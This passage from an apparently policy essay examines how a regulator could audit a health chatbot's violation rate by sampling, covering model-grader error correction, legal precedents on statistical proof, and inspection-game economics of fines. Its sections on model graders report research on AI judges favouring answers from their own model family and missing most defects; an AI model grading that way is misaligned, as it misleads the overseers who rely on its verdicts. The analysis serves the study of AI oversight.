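Human graders with the same error rates would cause the same problem. A second person could check every flagged conversation, which would mean rereading only about 29 of the 1,000 in the sample. If the two graders' mistakes were independent, about eight real violations and less than one false positive would remain, for a measured rate of about 0.85%. That is slightly too low, but when a fine is at stake, an underestimate is more acceptable than an overestimate. The mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, though, because Pinterest's specialists find that most false positives are borderline cases, which could mislead a second grader too.

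### Correcting the measured rate

If the regulator knows the grader's error rates, it can work backwards to the true rate. Let m be the measured rate, p the true rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. Flags come from real violations that the grader catches and harmless conversations that it wrongly flags:

m = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Collecting the terms with p gives m = (1 − Sp) + p × (Se + Sp − 1), and therefore:

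p = (m + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. For the chatbot, it gives (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1), or 0.0088 / 0.88, which is the true rate of 1%.

In practice, the regulator has to estimate the grader's error rates from conversations that people have checked, and this adds uncertainty. The variance, which is the square of the standard error, is approximately:

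Var(p) = [Var(m) + p² × Var(Se) + (1 − p)² × Var(Sp)] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Suppose a model grades 10,000 conversations, and people have tested it on 200 known violations and 1,000 harmless conversations. If its error rates were known exactly, the corrected estimate would have a standard error of 0.19 percentage points. Uncertainty in the error rates raises this to 0.53 points. The corrected estimate would then have to exceed about 1.9%, rather than about 1.3%, to support a finding at the 95% level.

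Almost all the extra uncertainty comes from estimating the model's specificity. Even if the model graded all 10 million conversations, the standard error would fall only to 0.50 percentage points. The regulator would do better to have people read 1,200 random conversations instead, which would give a standard error of 0.29 points if they judged correctly.

The correction can also produce impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of four corrected rates for one set of recommendations were negative because specificity was estimated from only three labels. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which looks for pregnancies in police crash reports, warns that when about one case in a thousand is real, a corrected count is meaningless unless specificity is nearly perfect. It therefore applies the correction only within a group of reports where pregnancies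 are far more common. A chatbot regulator could do the same for conversations that a filter has flagged, but it would still need people to read a sample of the unflagged ones.

A grader's error rates measured on one chatbot's answers may not apply to another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) calculated the denominator of the correction, sensitivity + specificity − 1, for models grading answers to biology questions. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that does no better than chance. For one grader, it was 0.38 on answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another. Using the same error rates for different models can even make the worse model appear better with high statistical confidence.

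### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference avoids having to assume that error rates carry over from one chatbot to another. It measures the gap between model and human verdicts on the conversations under audit, and subtracts it from the model's result. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the calculation, which for the health chatbot could go like this:

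1. A model grades 100,000 random conversations and flags 2,880, or 2.88%.
2. People grade a random 2,000 of those conversations and find 20 violations, or 1.00%.
3. The model had flagged 58 of the same 2,000, or 2.90%, which is 1.90 percentage points more than the people did.
4. Subtracting this gap from the model's rate for all 100,000 gives an estimate of 0.98%.

The conversations that people judge must be a random sample, because otherwise the gap might be different in the remaining 98,000. The method also assumes that people's verdicts are correct, so their mistakes remain in the estimate.

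With a grader this inaccurate, the basic version is a bad bargain. Its standard error is 0.32 points, but the people's 2,000 verdicts alone would give 0.22. A refinement called PPI++ prevents a poor grader from doing this damage by adjusting how much the model's results count:

estimate = people's rate + λ × (model's rate in the full sample − model's rate in the people's part)

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic version, and setting it to 0 ignores the model. The best value here is about 0.31, which lowers the standard error to 0.19 points. Without the model, people would have to read about 2,700 conversations to be as precise. The regulator gains much more from a model that rarely flags harmless conversations. If the model's specificity were 99.9% instead of 98%, the same 2,000 human verdicts would give as precise an estimate as about 9,700 verdicts without the model.

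In Fiedler's simulations, 95% confidence intervals from PPI++ contained the true value close to 95% of the time, even when the grader was poor. Intervals from the Rogan-Gladen correction often did not reach that level when two models shared the same error rates.

For its daily measurements, Pinterest has a model label the whole sample and people check a random part, but it normally reports the uncorrected rate. It applies the Rogan-Gladen correction when the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between model and human labels gets large enough to look like a real trend. That is reasonable for spotting trends inside a company. But a regulator deciding on a fine should always correct the rate, because even a small bias could put the measured rate over the tolerance when the true rate is just under it.

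### Having models grade every output

Models might be able to grade every conversation instead of only a sample. The health chatbot has about 330,000 conversations a day, and Pinterest's system already labels more than a million items a day at about 5% of the cost of human review. Grading everything would remove sampling error and find many individual violations, including rare ones that a sample of 1,000 would almost certainly miss.

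But grading every conversation does not remove the grader's errors. The model in the earlier example would flag 2.88% of all 10 million conversations. The regulator would know that figure exactly, but as an estimate of the violation rate it would be off by a factor of nearly three.

Graders can also miss violations. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a model grader in commercial use that caught only about a fifth of the defects in conversations with agents that handle transactions. If such a grader flagged 10% of conversations, the true share with defects might be anywhere from 29% to 56%, by a rough calculation. In one set of conversations it flagged nothing, and no correction can recover the true rate from a count of zero. A provider that relied on this grader could honestly report zero violations even if some had occurred.

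Vadlamani and colleagues ask who audits the auditor when an AI model does the auditing. The most direct answer is to have people check a random sample of the model's judgments. If people checked 3,000 harmless conversations and the model had flagged none of them, the regulator could be 95% confident that the model's false-positive rate was below about 0.1%. To estimate how many violations the model missed, people would also have to read conversations it had passed.

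The size of the human sample also limits how precise the estimate can be. In the PPI++ example, 2,000 human verdicts combined with model grades for 100,000 conversations give about the same precision as 2,735 human verdicts alone. Having the model grade all 10 million conversations would raise that figure only to about 2,755. Grading everything is more useful for finding violations to investigate and identifying suspicious conversations to sample more heavily.

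### Graders that favour their own model family

A model grader may be more lenient towards answers from the model it is based on. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 medical questions from physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models did. This bias ranged from 0.32 places for one Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Models also favoured answers from their own model family.

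Hiding the models' names did not reduce the bias, which was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown, so the graders were probably responding to style or reasoning. Physicians had not finished their own blind review of the answers, so the rankings show that models disagree about their own work but not which of them is right.

Yes-or-no criteria don't remove the bias either. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that software could check, such as whether code passed a test. GPT-5 judged code correctly 97% of the time, but it was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failed code as that of unrelated models. On health conversations, the bias shifted some models' scores by up to 10 points. Criteria that penalize bad behaviour, as the dose rule does, were especially prone to the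 bias. A majority vote of models from different families reduced it but did not eliminate it.

The bias isn't universal. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* reports no significant favouritism by a grader towards a model from the same company. Because the bias varies and can severely affect an audit, a regulator should measure it for each grader and provider. Suppose the chatbot's true violation rate is 2%, twice the permitted rate, and a grader from its own family has a sensitivity of only 60% and a specificity of 99% on its conversations. The grader would flag 2.18% of the conversations. If the regulator corrected that figure using the 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity it had measured on other companies' chatbots, it would estimate a violation rate of 0.2% and wrongly conclude that the provider was well within the limit.

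### Blind grading and contested verdicts

Reviewers also judge more fairly when they know less about what is at stake. A reviewer who knows that the count stands at 15, one short of a finding, may judge the next conversation differently. The regulator can prevent this by mixing conversations from several providers and hiding the providers' names and the running count.

Reviewers checking a model's work should not see its verdict before reaching their own. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the form for human labellers displayed the model's verdict, which biased them towards agreeing with it. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians instead judged each answer without seeing the model's verdict or each other's. The study tested each physician by comparing that physician's verdicts with those of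 the other two, and a fourth physician decided where those two disagreed.

The provider should be able to see every conversation counted as a violation and contest the verdict. It may know facts that the reviewers missed, such as a clinician's instructions that the user described earlier in the conversation. A new reviewer who doesn't know the first verdict could then judge the contested conversations, ideally mixed with some uncontested ones.

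Contests can bias the result, however, because a provider has no reason to point out violations that the reviewers missed. If reviewers find 18 violations in a sample of 1,000 and the provider gets three overturned, the remaining 15 are too few for a finding. To balance this, the regulator could have the same reviewers recheck a random 200 of the 982 conversations that passed. One missed violation among the 200 would suggest about five among all 982. An estimate based on one conversation is weak evidence, so a regulator that expects many contests should recheck more than 200.

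## Turning an estimate into a finding and a penalty

After graders judge the sample, the regulator must decide what the count of violations proves. Any count could be the result of luck, so the decision rule also determines who bears the risk of an unlucky sample. That risk should fall on whoever is trying to prove something. To punish a provider, the regulator should have to show that the lower confidence bound on the violation rate is above the tolerance, and to earn a certificate, the provider should have to show that the upper bound is below it.

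Suppose the regulator reads 1,200 of the health chatbot's conversations, its graders make no mistakes, and it accepts a 5% risk of wrongly finding a breach and a 5% risk of wrongly certifying compliance. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the sample will contain 12 violations on average. It will contain 19 or more 3.7% of the time and 18 or more 6.2% of the time, so the regulator needs at least 19 violations to find a breach. The sample will contain six or fewer 4.5% of the time and seven or fewer 8.8% of the time, so the regulator can certify compliance only if there are six or fewer. If there are seven to 18, it can do neither.

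| True violation rate | Six or fewer (compliance) | Seven to 18 (neither) | 19 or more (breach) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 93% | 7% | About 0% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 39% | About 0% |
| 1% | 4.5% | 91.8% | 3.7% |
| 1.5% | 0.1% | 56% | 44% |
| 2% | About 0% | 13% | 87% |

A provider that violates the rule at half the permitted rate would fail to get its certificate about four times in ten. With exactly 12 violations, the lower bound on the provider's rate is about 0.6% and the upper bound about 1.6%, so the regulator learns little about whether that rate exceeds the permitted one.

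### What to do when the count proves neither

The simplest way to handle an inconclusive result is to rule against whoever has the burden of proof, so the provider pays no fine but gets no certificate. This works well if the certificate is useful but optional, for example because hospitals ask for it. If the chatbot can't operate without one, the burden of proof would decide many cases, and many compliant providers would have to shut down or pay for much larger samples.

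The regulator could also read a second sample when the first is inconclusive. Suppose it announces in advance that 20 or more violations in the first 1,200 conversations will prove a breach. A count from seven to 19 will lead to a fresh sample of 4,000 from the same month, in which 54 or more violations will prove a breach. The regulator has to raise the first threshold from 19 to 20 because the second sample gives it another chance to make a false finding. A provider at exactly 1% would then face a false finding about 4% of the time. For a provider at 1.5%, the chance of a finding would rise from 44% to about 87%. At ten minutes a conversation, the second sample would take about 670 hours to read.

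Some measures need less proof than a fine. The regulator could send a warning at 13 violations and ask the provider to explain each one and propose a fix. A provider with a true rate of 0.5% would get an undeserved warning less than 1% of the time. A provider at exactly 1% would get one 42% of the time, which seems acceptable if the warning carries no penalty and the regulator doesn't present it to the public as a finding.

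### How Medicare bills for the lower limit

The United States has long used samples to decide how much money doctors and hospitals must return. Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, pays too many claims for anyone to check them all. Its contractors review a random sample of one biller's claims from a given period, work out how much Medicare overpaid on each, and extrapolate, or project the result to all the biller's claims from that period.

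Congress restricted extrapolation in 2003. A contractor can extrapolate only if there is a "sustained or high level of payment error", or if it has documented that teaching the biller the rules failed to correct the errors. *Change in Statistical Sampling Instructions* (2005), from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, put the restriction into the agency's manual with a loose list of acceptable evidence, including small "probe samples" and data analysis. CMS's *Guidance Regarding the Use of Statistical Sampling for Overpayment Estimation* (2019) is stricter, and its examples include an error rate of at least 50% in an earlier review, a history of similar billing problems and allegations from employees. By law, neither an administrative judge nor a court can review the decision that the error level was high enough, so a doctor can contest the amount but not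 that decision.

In most cases, the contractor demands the lower limit of a one-sided 90% confidence interval for the total overpayment. Suppose a clinic has 20,000 paid claims, and reviewers examine 100 of them. The average overpayment is $40 a claim, with a standard deviation of $90. The best estimate of the total overpayment is 20,000 × $40, or $800,000, and its standard error is 20,000 × $90 / √100, or $180,000. The lower limit is $800,000 − 1.28 × $180,000, or about $570,000. If reviewers examined 400 claims and found the same average and standard deviation, the lower limit would be about $685,000.

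Under this method, a small sample is still valid, but the government recovers less money because the estimate is less precise. The contractor can therefore weigh the cost of reading more claims against the extra recovery. CMS says the method works to the biller's financial advantage, though it lets contractors demand the full estimate when precision is high and there are sound statistical reasons. Fraud contractors need the agency's approval before sending findings above $500,000 or a quarter of the biller's Medicare revenue for the past year.

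A law that fined chatbot providers for each violation could use the same method. If a sample of 1,200 conversations contained 30 violations, the estimate would be 2.5%, or 250,000 conversations a month. The 90% lower limit is about 1.9%, so the provider would pay for roughly 190,000. The next section covers how large the fine should be.

Two accounting rules also affect the total. Claims without the requested records count as overpaid in full, so a biller gains nothing by losing a damaging file. Underpayments count as negative overpayments, so the biller gets credit for mistakes that cost it money.

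### How billers challenge an extrapolation

Under a 1986 Medicare ruling, a sample is presumed valid unless the biller shows otherwise. The biller can challenge either the statistics or the decisions on individual claims. In *Chaves County Home Health Service v. Sullivan* (1991), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the use of sampling.

The 2019 CMS guidance makes it hard for a biller to challenge the statistics. It requires a statistician to approve the method, but a contractor's failure to follow the manual doesn't by itself invalidate the result. The biller has to show an error in the method that affects the amount owed. Arguing that 100 claims are too few will fail, because the lower confidence limit already accounts for the sample's size.

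Contractors therefore have to keep enough documentation for someone else to repeat the work, including the list of claims they drew from and the starting value for the random numbers. Without these, a biller can reasonably ask how anyone knows the contractor didn't draw several samples and keep the worst, and a chatbot regulator should expect the same question.

In the example, each sampled claim stands for 200 claims, so overturning a single $300 denial lowers the estimate by $60,000. Doctors and hospitals therefore have good reason to argue over every claim in the sample.

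### The fight over Medicare Advantage

Extrapolation has a weaker legal basis in Medicare Advantage, where Medicare pays private insurers a monthly amount for each member, and more for sicker members. Insurers report the diagnoses that determine these payments. In its risk adjustment data validation audits, CMS checks whether the medical records of a sample of members support those diagnoses.

In early 2023, CMS issued a rule allowing it to extrapolate from these samples to an insurer's whole contract, starting with payments for 2018. According to the American Action Forum, a policy institute, the rule also rejected a "fee-for-service adjuster", an allowance for errors in traditional Medicare's own records. Insurers argue that they need the adjuster because Medicare used those unaudited records to set their payment rates, so holding them to perfect records would leave them underpaid. The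 adjuster would in effect be a tolerance, and CMS had said in 2012 that it would apply one.

The insurer Humana sued, and a federal court in Texas struck down the rule on 25 September 2025. The court found that CMS had not given the public fair notice, because the final rule was not a "logical outgrowth" of the one proposed in 2018. CMS had defended dropping the adjuster with a statistical study in the proposal and with a legal argument in the final rule. The court refused to treat the mistake as harmless. Crowell's *Court Vacates CMS’s 2023 Final Rule on RADV Audits* quotes its reference to the "enormous unforeseen costs" for insurers that had relied on the old policy from 2018 to 2023. The actuarial firm Milliman stresses that the ruling did not address the rule's substance.

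The government has appealed. Its *Defendants' Opening Brief* (2026) argues that the proposal gave enough notice. Georgetown Law's case tracker, *Humana Inc. et al. v. Kennedy et al*, lists filings up to May 2026 but no decision.

CMS started again on 16 November 2026, when it proposed new changes to the audits. It expects them to bring in about $9 billion for each payment year, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026). Public comments are due by 19 January 2027. The changes are part of a larger anti-fraud rule, which CMS expects to save $90 billion over ten years (Vaidya, *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud*, 2026).

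The $9 billion almost certainly depends on extrapolation. In 2025, CMS planned to check between 35 and 200 records a year for each of about 550 plans. Even if CMS sampled 200 members from every plan, it would have to recover about $82,000 per sampled member to reach $9 billion without extrapolating, several times what Medicare pays for a typical member in a year.

An AI regulator could avoid much of this trouble by publishing its sampling method, tolerance and penalty formula before the audit period begins. Humana could argue that it had priced its plans under one set of rules and faced audits under another. A chatbot provider could make a similar argument if the regulator applied a new tolerance to last year's conversations.

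### How food benefits hold states to a sampled error rate

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps poor households buy food, is closer to the chatbot rule because it penalizes states based on their error rates. The federal government pays for the benefits, but states decide who qualifies and for how much. Each month, every state reviews a random sample of households that receive benefits. Federal reviewers recheck some of these cases, and the government adjusts the state's error rate for the differences they find, much as one would use human verdicts to correct a model grader's.

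The payment error rate is the total of all overpayments and underpayments in the sample divided by the total benefits paid. Unlike in Medicare, underpayments don't offset overpayments, because the rule concerns accuracy and underpayments harm households. Small errors, up to $57 a month in fiscal year 2025, don't count.

A state becomes liable if, for two years in a row, there is a 95% probability that its error rate is above 105% of the national rate. The amount is:

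liability = 10% × (state's error rate − 6%) × benefits issued in the state that year

The national rate was 10.93% in fiscal year 2024, so the threshold was about 11.5%. Suppose a state issues $2 billion in benefits and has an estimated rate of 13%, with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. The lower bound is 13% − 1.645 × 0.7, or about 11.8%, which is above the threshold. After a second such year, the state would owe 10% × 7% × $2 billion, or $14 million. A state with an estimate of 12.5% and the same standard error would owe nothing, because its lower bound would be just under the threshold.

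The threshold depends on the national rate, so it rises when states get worse together. A regulator that judged chatbots against the industry average would have the same problem, and might find no violations in a year when every chatbot got worse.

Congress added a much larger consequence in 2025. From fiscal year 2028, which begins in October 2027, states must pay part of the cost of the benefits themselves, depending on their error rate:

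| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs | Cost to a state with $2 billion in benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% | Nothing |
| 6% to below 8% | 5% | $100 million |
| 8% to below 10% | 10% | $200 million |
| 10% or more | 15% | $300 million |

In 2028 a state can choose between its 2025 and 2026 error rates, and after that the rate from three years earlier applies. The state with a 13% error rate would pay $300 million a year, over 20 times its liability under the older formula.

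The new law compares the estimate with each threshold, without a confidence bound. With the same standard error of 0.7 points, a state with a true rate of 5.5% has a 24% chance of an estimate of 6% or more, which would cost it $100 million, and a state with a true rate of 6.5% has the same chance of paying nothing. Congress could have reduced the role of chance by using a lower bound, or by making the share rise gradually with the rate so that a small sampling error had a small effect.

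The law also delays cost-sharing by up to two years for states with the highest error rates, roughly 13.3% and above. A state at 13% in both 2025 and 2026 would start paying in 2028, while one at 13.5% would start later. The delay gives struggling states time to improve, but it also means that a state just under the threshold would save hundreds of millions of dollars if its error rate were slightly higher.

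### States that biased their own samples

States had manipulated their error rates when much less money was at stake. The federal government used to pay bonuses for low rates, and several states hired a consulting firm to help lower theirs. The Justice Department alleged that the firm's methods biased the reviews. Reviewers examined cases with apparent errors more closely than cases that seemed correct, looking for reasons to reduce or remove the errors. They also found reasons to drop some cases with errors from the sample.

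In 2017 Virginia agreed to pay about $7.1 million, Wisconsin about $7 million and Alaska about $2.5 million to settle these allegations. Texas settled for about $15.3 million and Florida for about $17.5 million.

As with contested verdicts on a chatbot, one-sided rechecking biases the result even if the state draws its sample honestly. If reviewers recheck only the 60 apparent errors among 1,000 cases and overturn 20, the measured error rate falls from 6% to 4%, however many errors remain undetected in the other 940. Federal reviewers relied heavily on the states' files, so they could miss evidence that a state's reviewers had left out.

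The US Department of Agriculture, which runs SNAP, found problems with the data from 42 of 53 state agencies, which it had been using to reward and penalize states. It published no national error rate for 2015 or 2016. The official rate rose from 3.66% in 2014 to 6.30% in 2017. Some of that increase probably came from better measurement rather than worse administration, but nobody can say how much because the earlier data were unreliable.

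### What the court decided in Supreme Beef

The same department had already lost a court case over another sampling rule. In 1996 it set limits on how often raw meat could test positive for Salmonella, a bacterium that causes food poisoning. For ground beef, inspectors took a set of 53 samples on different days, and a plant passed if no more than five tested positive. A plant that failed three sets in a row could lose its federal inspectors, without whom it couldn't legally sell meat.

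The department based the limit on a national average of 7.5%. A plant at that rate would pass a set about 80% of the time, so a single failure was weak evidence. But it would fail three sets in a row less than 1% of the time, while a plant at 15% would do so about 56% of the time.

Supreme Beef Processors, a beef-grinding company in Dallas, failed three sets of tests. In the first set, 47% of samples tested positive, and in the second, 20.8%. When the department moved to withdraw its inspectors in 1999, the company sued.

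In *Supreme Beef Processors v. USDA* (2001), the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals held that the Salmonella standard exceeded the department's authority under the Federal Meat Inspection Act. The department relied on a provision that treats meat as adulterated if it was prepared, packed or held under "insanitary conditions" that may have made it harmful. The court read this as a rule about conditions in the plant. Salmonella can already be in the beef a grinder buys, so a clean plant could fail the test because of its suppliers. The court also relied on the view that Salmonella does not by itself make raw meat adulterated, since ordinary cooking kills it. The department therefore couldn't substitute the test results for evidence of insanitary conditions.

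The court did not hold that 53 samples were too few or that an agency can never enforce a limit by sampling. The department kept testing for Salmonella after the ruling. It couldn't shut a plant solely because of a failed set, but it used the failure as a reason to inspect the plant more closely.

The decision suggests that regulators could face a similar defence if they enforced existing AI laws by sampling. Under California's SB 1119, for example, a companion chatbot operator with a high rate could say that it had taken the "reasonable measures" the act requires and that the fault lay in the model it bought from another company, just as Supreme Beef could blame its suppliers. A court might accept the rate as evidence but not as proof. To rule out this defence, the legislature would have to forbid the rate itself, by making the operator responsible for what its chatbot tells users wherever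 the fault originated.

### When American courts accept statistical proof

Two Supreme Court cases show how far plaintiffs can use samples to prove claims in private lawsuits. Neither directly governs a regulator's power to fine a company, but a provider's lawyers would certainly cite them.

In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes* (2011), women who said the retailer had discriminated against them in pay and promotion sought to sue as a class of about 1.5 million. Their evidence included a statistical analysis showing disparities between men and women across the company's regions. The Supreme Court found, five to four, that the women had not shown a common question that a single trial could answer. Wal-Mart left pay and promotion decisions largely to local managers, so a regional disparity could have come from a small number of stores.

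The Court also unanimously rejected a lower court's plan for calculating back pay. The lower court would have examined a sample of the women's claims, found what share were valid, and multiplied the number of remaining claims by that share and by the average award. The Supreme Court called this "Trial by Formula". Wal-Mart had a right to argue that it had a lawful reason for its decision about each woman, and a procedural rule for class actions could not take that right away.

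In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), by contrast, the Supreme Court voted six to two to uphold an award based on sample averages. Workers at a pork plant in Iowa said the company owed them overtime for time spent putting on and taking off protective gear. Tyson had kept no records of that time. An expert made 744 video recordings and estimated an average of 18 minutes a day in some departments and 21.25 minutes in another. The workers added these averages to their recorded hours, and a jury awarded the class about $2.9 million.

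The Court distinguished the two cases by asking whether each worker could have used the sample in an individual lawsuit. The Tyson workers did similar jobs in the same plant, and an older precedent allowed workers to prove their hours by reasonable inference when their employer had failed to record them. A Wal-Mart employee could not have used the conduct of managers in other stores to prove that her own manager discriminated against her. The Court declined to make a general rule for or against statistical evidence.

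A chatbot looks more like the pork plant than like Wal-Mart, because one company controls the system and users receive answers from the same model. But the chatbot's advice depends on what each user asks, and a user who got good advice has no claim. Even if a sample showed that 2% of conversations contained dangerous advice, it couldn't show that a particular user had received it. The pork plant decision may matter most for providers that delete their logs, since a court could be more willing to accept an estimate when the company itself has made better evidence unavailable.

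Lower courts have also disagreed about using samples to prove fraud against Medicare. In the *Life Care Centers* case (2014), a federal court in Tennessee let the government use a sample of 400 patient admissions to argue that a nursing home chain had filed false claims for more than 54,000 admissions. In the *Vista Hospice Care* case (2016), a court in Texas rejected extrapolation because each claim depended on a doctor's judgment that a particular patient was dying. The dose rule would probably be easier to enforce than the rules in either case, since graders can judge a conversation from its text without examining the patient.

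### Whether statistics alone can justify liability

Philosophers have a more basic objection to statistical proof. L. Jonathan Cohen gave a famous example in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). Of 1,000 spectators at a rodeo, 499 paid and 501 climbed the fence. The organizers sue one spectator at random, and nobody knows whether he paid. The probability that he didn't is 50.1%, and a civil court normally requires only that a claim be more likely true than false. Yet it seems wrong to hold him liable on this evidence, and even worse to let the organizers win against all 1,000 spectators when 499 of them paid.

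Raising the probability doesn't clearly help. If 990 of the 1,000 had climbed the fence, the evidence would still not concern anything this man did. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) that the evidence must be causally connected to the act in an appropriate way. A witness who saw him on the fence would provide such a connection. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher, in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), ask whether the evidence would have been different if he had paid. The witness would probably not have reported seeing him, but the count of 501 unpaid seats would have been almost the same. They add that if courts held people liable on such evidence, buying a ticket would do almost nothing to protect anyone from a lawsuit.

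Frederick Schauer disagrees in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). He argues that evidence about individuals also rests on generalizations, such as how often witnesses in poor light identify the right person. He thinks discomfort with the rodeo case is not a good reason to prefer a less accurate kind of evidence.

An audit of a chatbot doesn't require settling this dispute, because the offence is the violation rate. In the rodeo case, the organizers use a fact about a crowd to convict one member of it. In the audit, the rate is a fact about the provider's own service, and the regulator measures it from that service's conversations. The provider's conduct caused the violations in the sample. The evidence would also probably have been different if the provider had complied. A true rate of 0.5% would almost never produce 19 violations in 1,200 conversations, while a rate of 2%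 would produce at least that many 87% of the time. Finally, the honest spectator had no way to protect himself, but a provider can lower its rate.

Some findings will still be false, and their share can be well above 5% even if each compliant provider has at most a 5% chance of being found in breach. Suppose the regulator audits 100 providers, 90 with a true rate of exactly 1% and ten with a rate of 2%. It would find about nine of the ten and about three of the 90 in breach, so about a quarter of its findings would be false. If the 90 had rates of 0.5% instead, almost none would be. The regulator can't tell from a single audit which situation it is in, which is a good reason to let a provider request a second, independent sample before it pays a large fine.

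The reply also doesn't cover every use of the result. If the regulator fines the provider for having a rate above 1%, the sample is direct evidence of the offence. If it instead charges the provider with 190,000 separate violations, graders have seen only 30 of them, and the regulator has inferred the rest, which the provider has had no chance to contest individually. Medicare accepts that inference because it is recovering money it shouldn't have paid. A legislature that wanted to punish providers would do better to define a single offence of exceeding the permitted rate and let the fine increase with the lower bound.

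## Setting audit frequency and fines so that compliance pays

Suppose the health chatbot's provider could save $500,000 a month by cutting back its safety checks, which would raise its violation rate from 1% to 2%. If the fine for a breach is $100,000, the provider makes money by breaking the rule even if the regulator catches it every month. To deter this, the fine has to be larger when audits are less likely to lead to one.

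Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that people break a rule when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in other ways. For a company that cares only about its average profit, compliance pays when:

chance of a fine × fine > gain from breaking the rule

If a provider has a one in ten chance of being fined, the fine must exceed $5 million to outweigh a $500,000 gain from breaking the rule. If the chance is one in two, the fine only has to exceed $1 million.

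Rare audits with enormous fines seem to be the cheapest way to meet the condition, because audits cost money and raising a fine costs almost nothing. Becker drew this conclusion for offenders who don't mind risk, but he also noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is harsh. Sampling also produces some false findings, so a compliant provider with an unlucky sample would have to pay the same enormous fine.

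### The inspection game

Becker's condition treats the chance of a fine as fixed, but inspectors also respond to what violators do. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, contrasts a driver deciding whether to speed with someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. The chance of rain doesn't depend on who carries an umbrella, but police will patrol less if nobody speeds.

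Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, describe this as an inspection game. In one version, a violator gains 5 points and the fine is 6 points. The inspector spends 5 points on an inspection and earns 10 if it finds a violation.

| | Inspector inspects | Inspector does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Other player violates | Violator −1, inspector +5 | Violator +5, inspector 0 |
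| Other player complies | Other player 0, inspector −5 | Both 0 |

Neither player can settle on a fixed choice. If the inspector always inspects, the other player complies. Inspections then waste 5 points each, so the inspector stops, and violating pays again. The only stable outcome is for both players to choose at random, with probabilities that leave the other player nothing to gain by changing:

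inspection rate = gain / fine = 5/6, or 83%

violation rate = inspection cost / inspector's reward = 5/10, or 50%

If the fine rises from 6 to 25, the inspection rate falls to 5/25, or 20%, but the violation rate stays at 50% because the fine doesn't appear in the second formula. If a larger fine did reduce violations, inspections would no longer cover their cost, and inspectors would cut back until violations became profitable again.

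People only partly behave as the theory predicts. Rauhut and Junker had 196 people play a version of the game in which they could steal from each other, with 15 rounds at each fine. Half the sessions started with the low fine and half with the high one. The larger fine reduced inspections, as predicted, but it reduced thefts more. The theory may still be a useful warning about budgets, because a legislature that cut a regulator's audit budget after two years with few violations would be acting like the inspector in the model.

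The same problem can arise when one AI model checks another. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, trained one model to solve programming problems and another to audit its answers. In their analysis, a harsher penalty for wrong answers deters the first model from giving them but also weakens the auditor's incentive to check. They therefore kept adjusting both models' rewards during training, which reduced hallucinations on programming tests by up to 52%.

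### Committing to an audit plan

A larger fine reduces violations in the model if the inspector can commit to a plan. With a gain of 5 from violating and a fine of 25, an inspector who credibly promises to inspect 21% of the time raises the expected fine to 0.21 × 25, or 5.25. That exceeds the gain, so a rational opponent would always comply. The inspector has to keep carrying out inspections that find nothing, so the plan makes sense only for a regulator that values compliance more than catching violators.

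*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this leadership. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) works out the best schedule for an inspector with a limited number of inspections. Suppose a regulator can conduct only one audit in 12 months, and a provider caught violating loses as much as it would otherwise have gained. The regulator should audit in the first month with probability 1 in 13, in the second with probability 1 in 12 if it hasn't yet used the audit, and so on. The provider will comply as long as an audit remains, but once it has seen the audit, it can violate freely for the rest of the year.

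An AI regulator could commit to auditing by setting the number of audits and the sample size in binding rules and budgeting enough to carry them out. It would still keep secret which conversations it would read.

Announcing an audit plan doesn't guarantee better compliance, though. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, model audits of whether AI companies remove people's data from trained models on request. In their model, the auditor's payoff includes revenue from fines minus the cost of testing, and it is always higher when the auditor announces how many tests it will run. But if the auditor gives that net revenue enough weight, it commits to fewer tests than it would have run in secret, and companies delete data less thoroughly. The result is theoretical, with simulations based on a small classifier of handwritten digits, but it is a good argument against funding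 a regulator from the fines it collects.

Offenders can sometimes commit themselves before the enforcer does. *Commitment versus Flexibility* considers violations that the enforcer can observe and the offender can't undo, so the enforcer can only respond after the fact. A provider that built its chatbot into millions of phones before the regulator had settled on a fine would be in a similarly strong position.

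### Auditing past offenders more often

Many laws cap fines below the level that Becker's condition requires. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington suggested a way to get more deterrence from a capped fine. He was partly trying to explain why American firms often obeyed pollution rules even though inspections were rare and fines were small. In his scheme, the regulator divides firms into an ordinary group and a target group, and inspects the target group more often. A firm that fails an inspection moves into the target group, and can leave only after passing an inspection.

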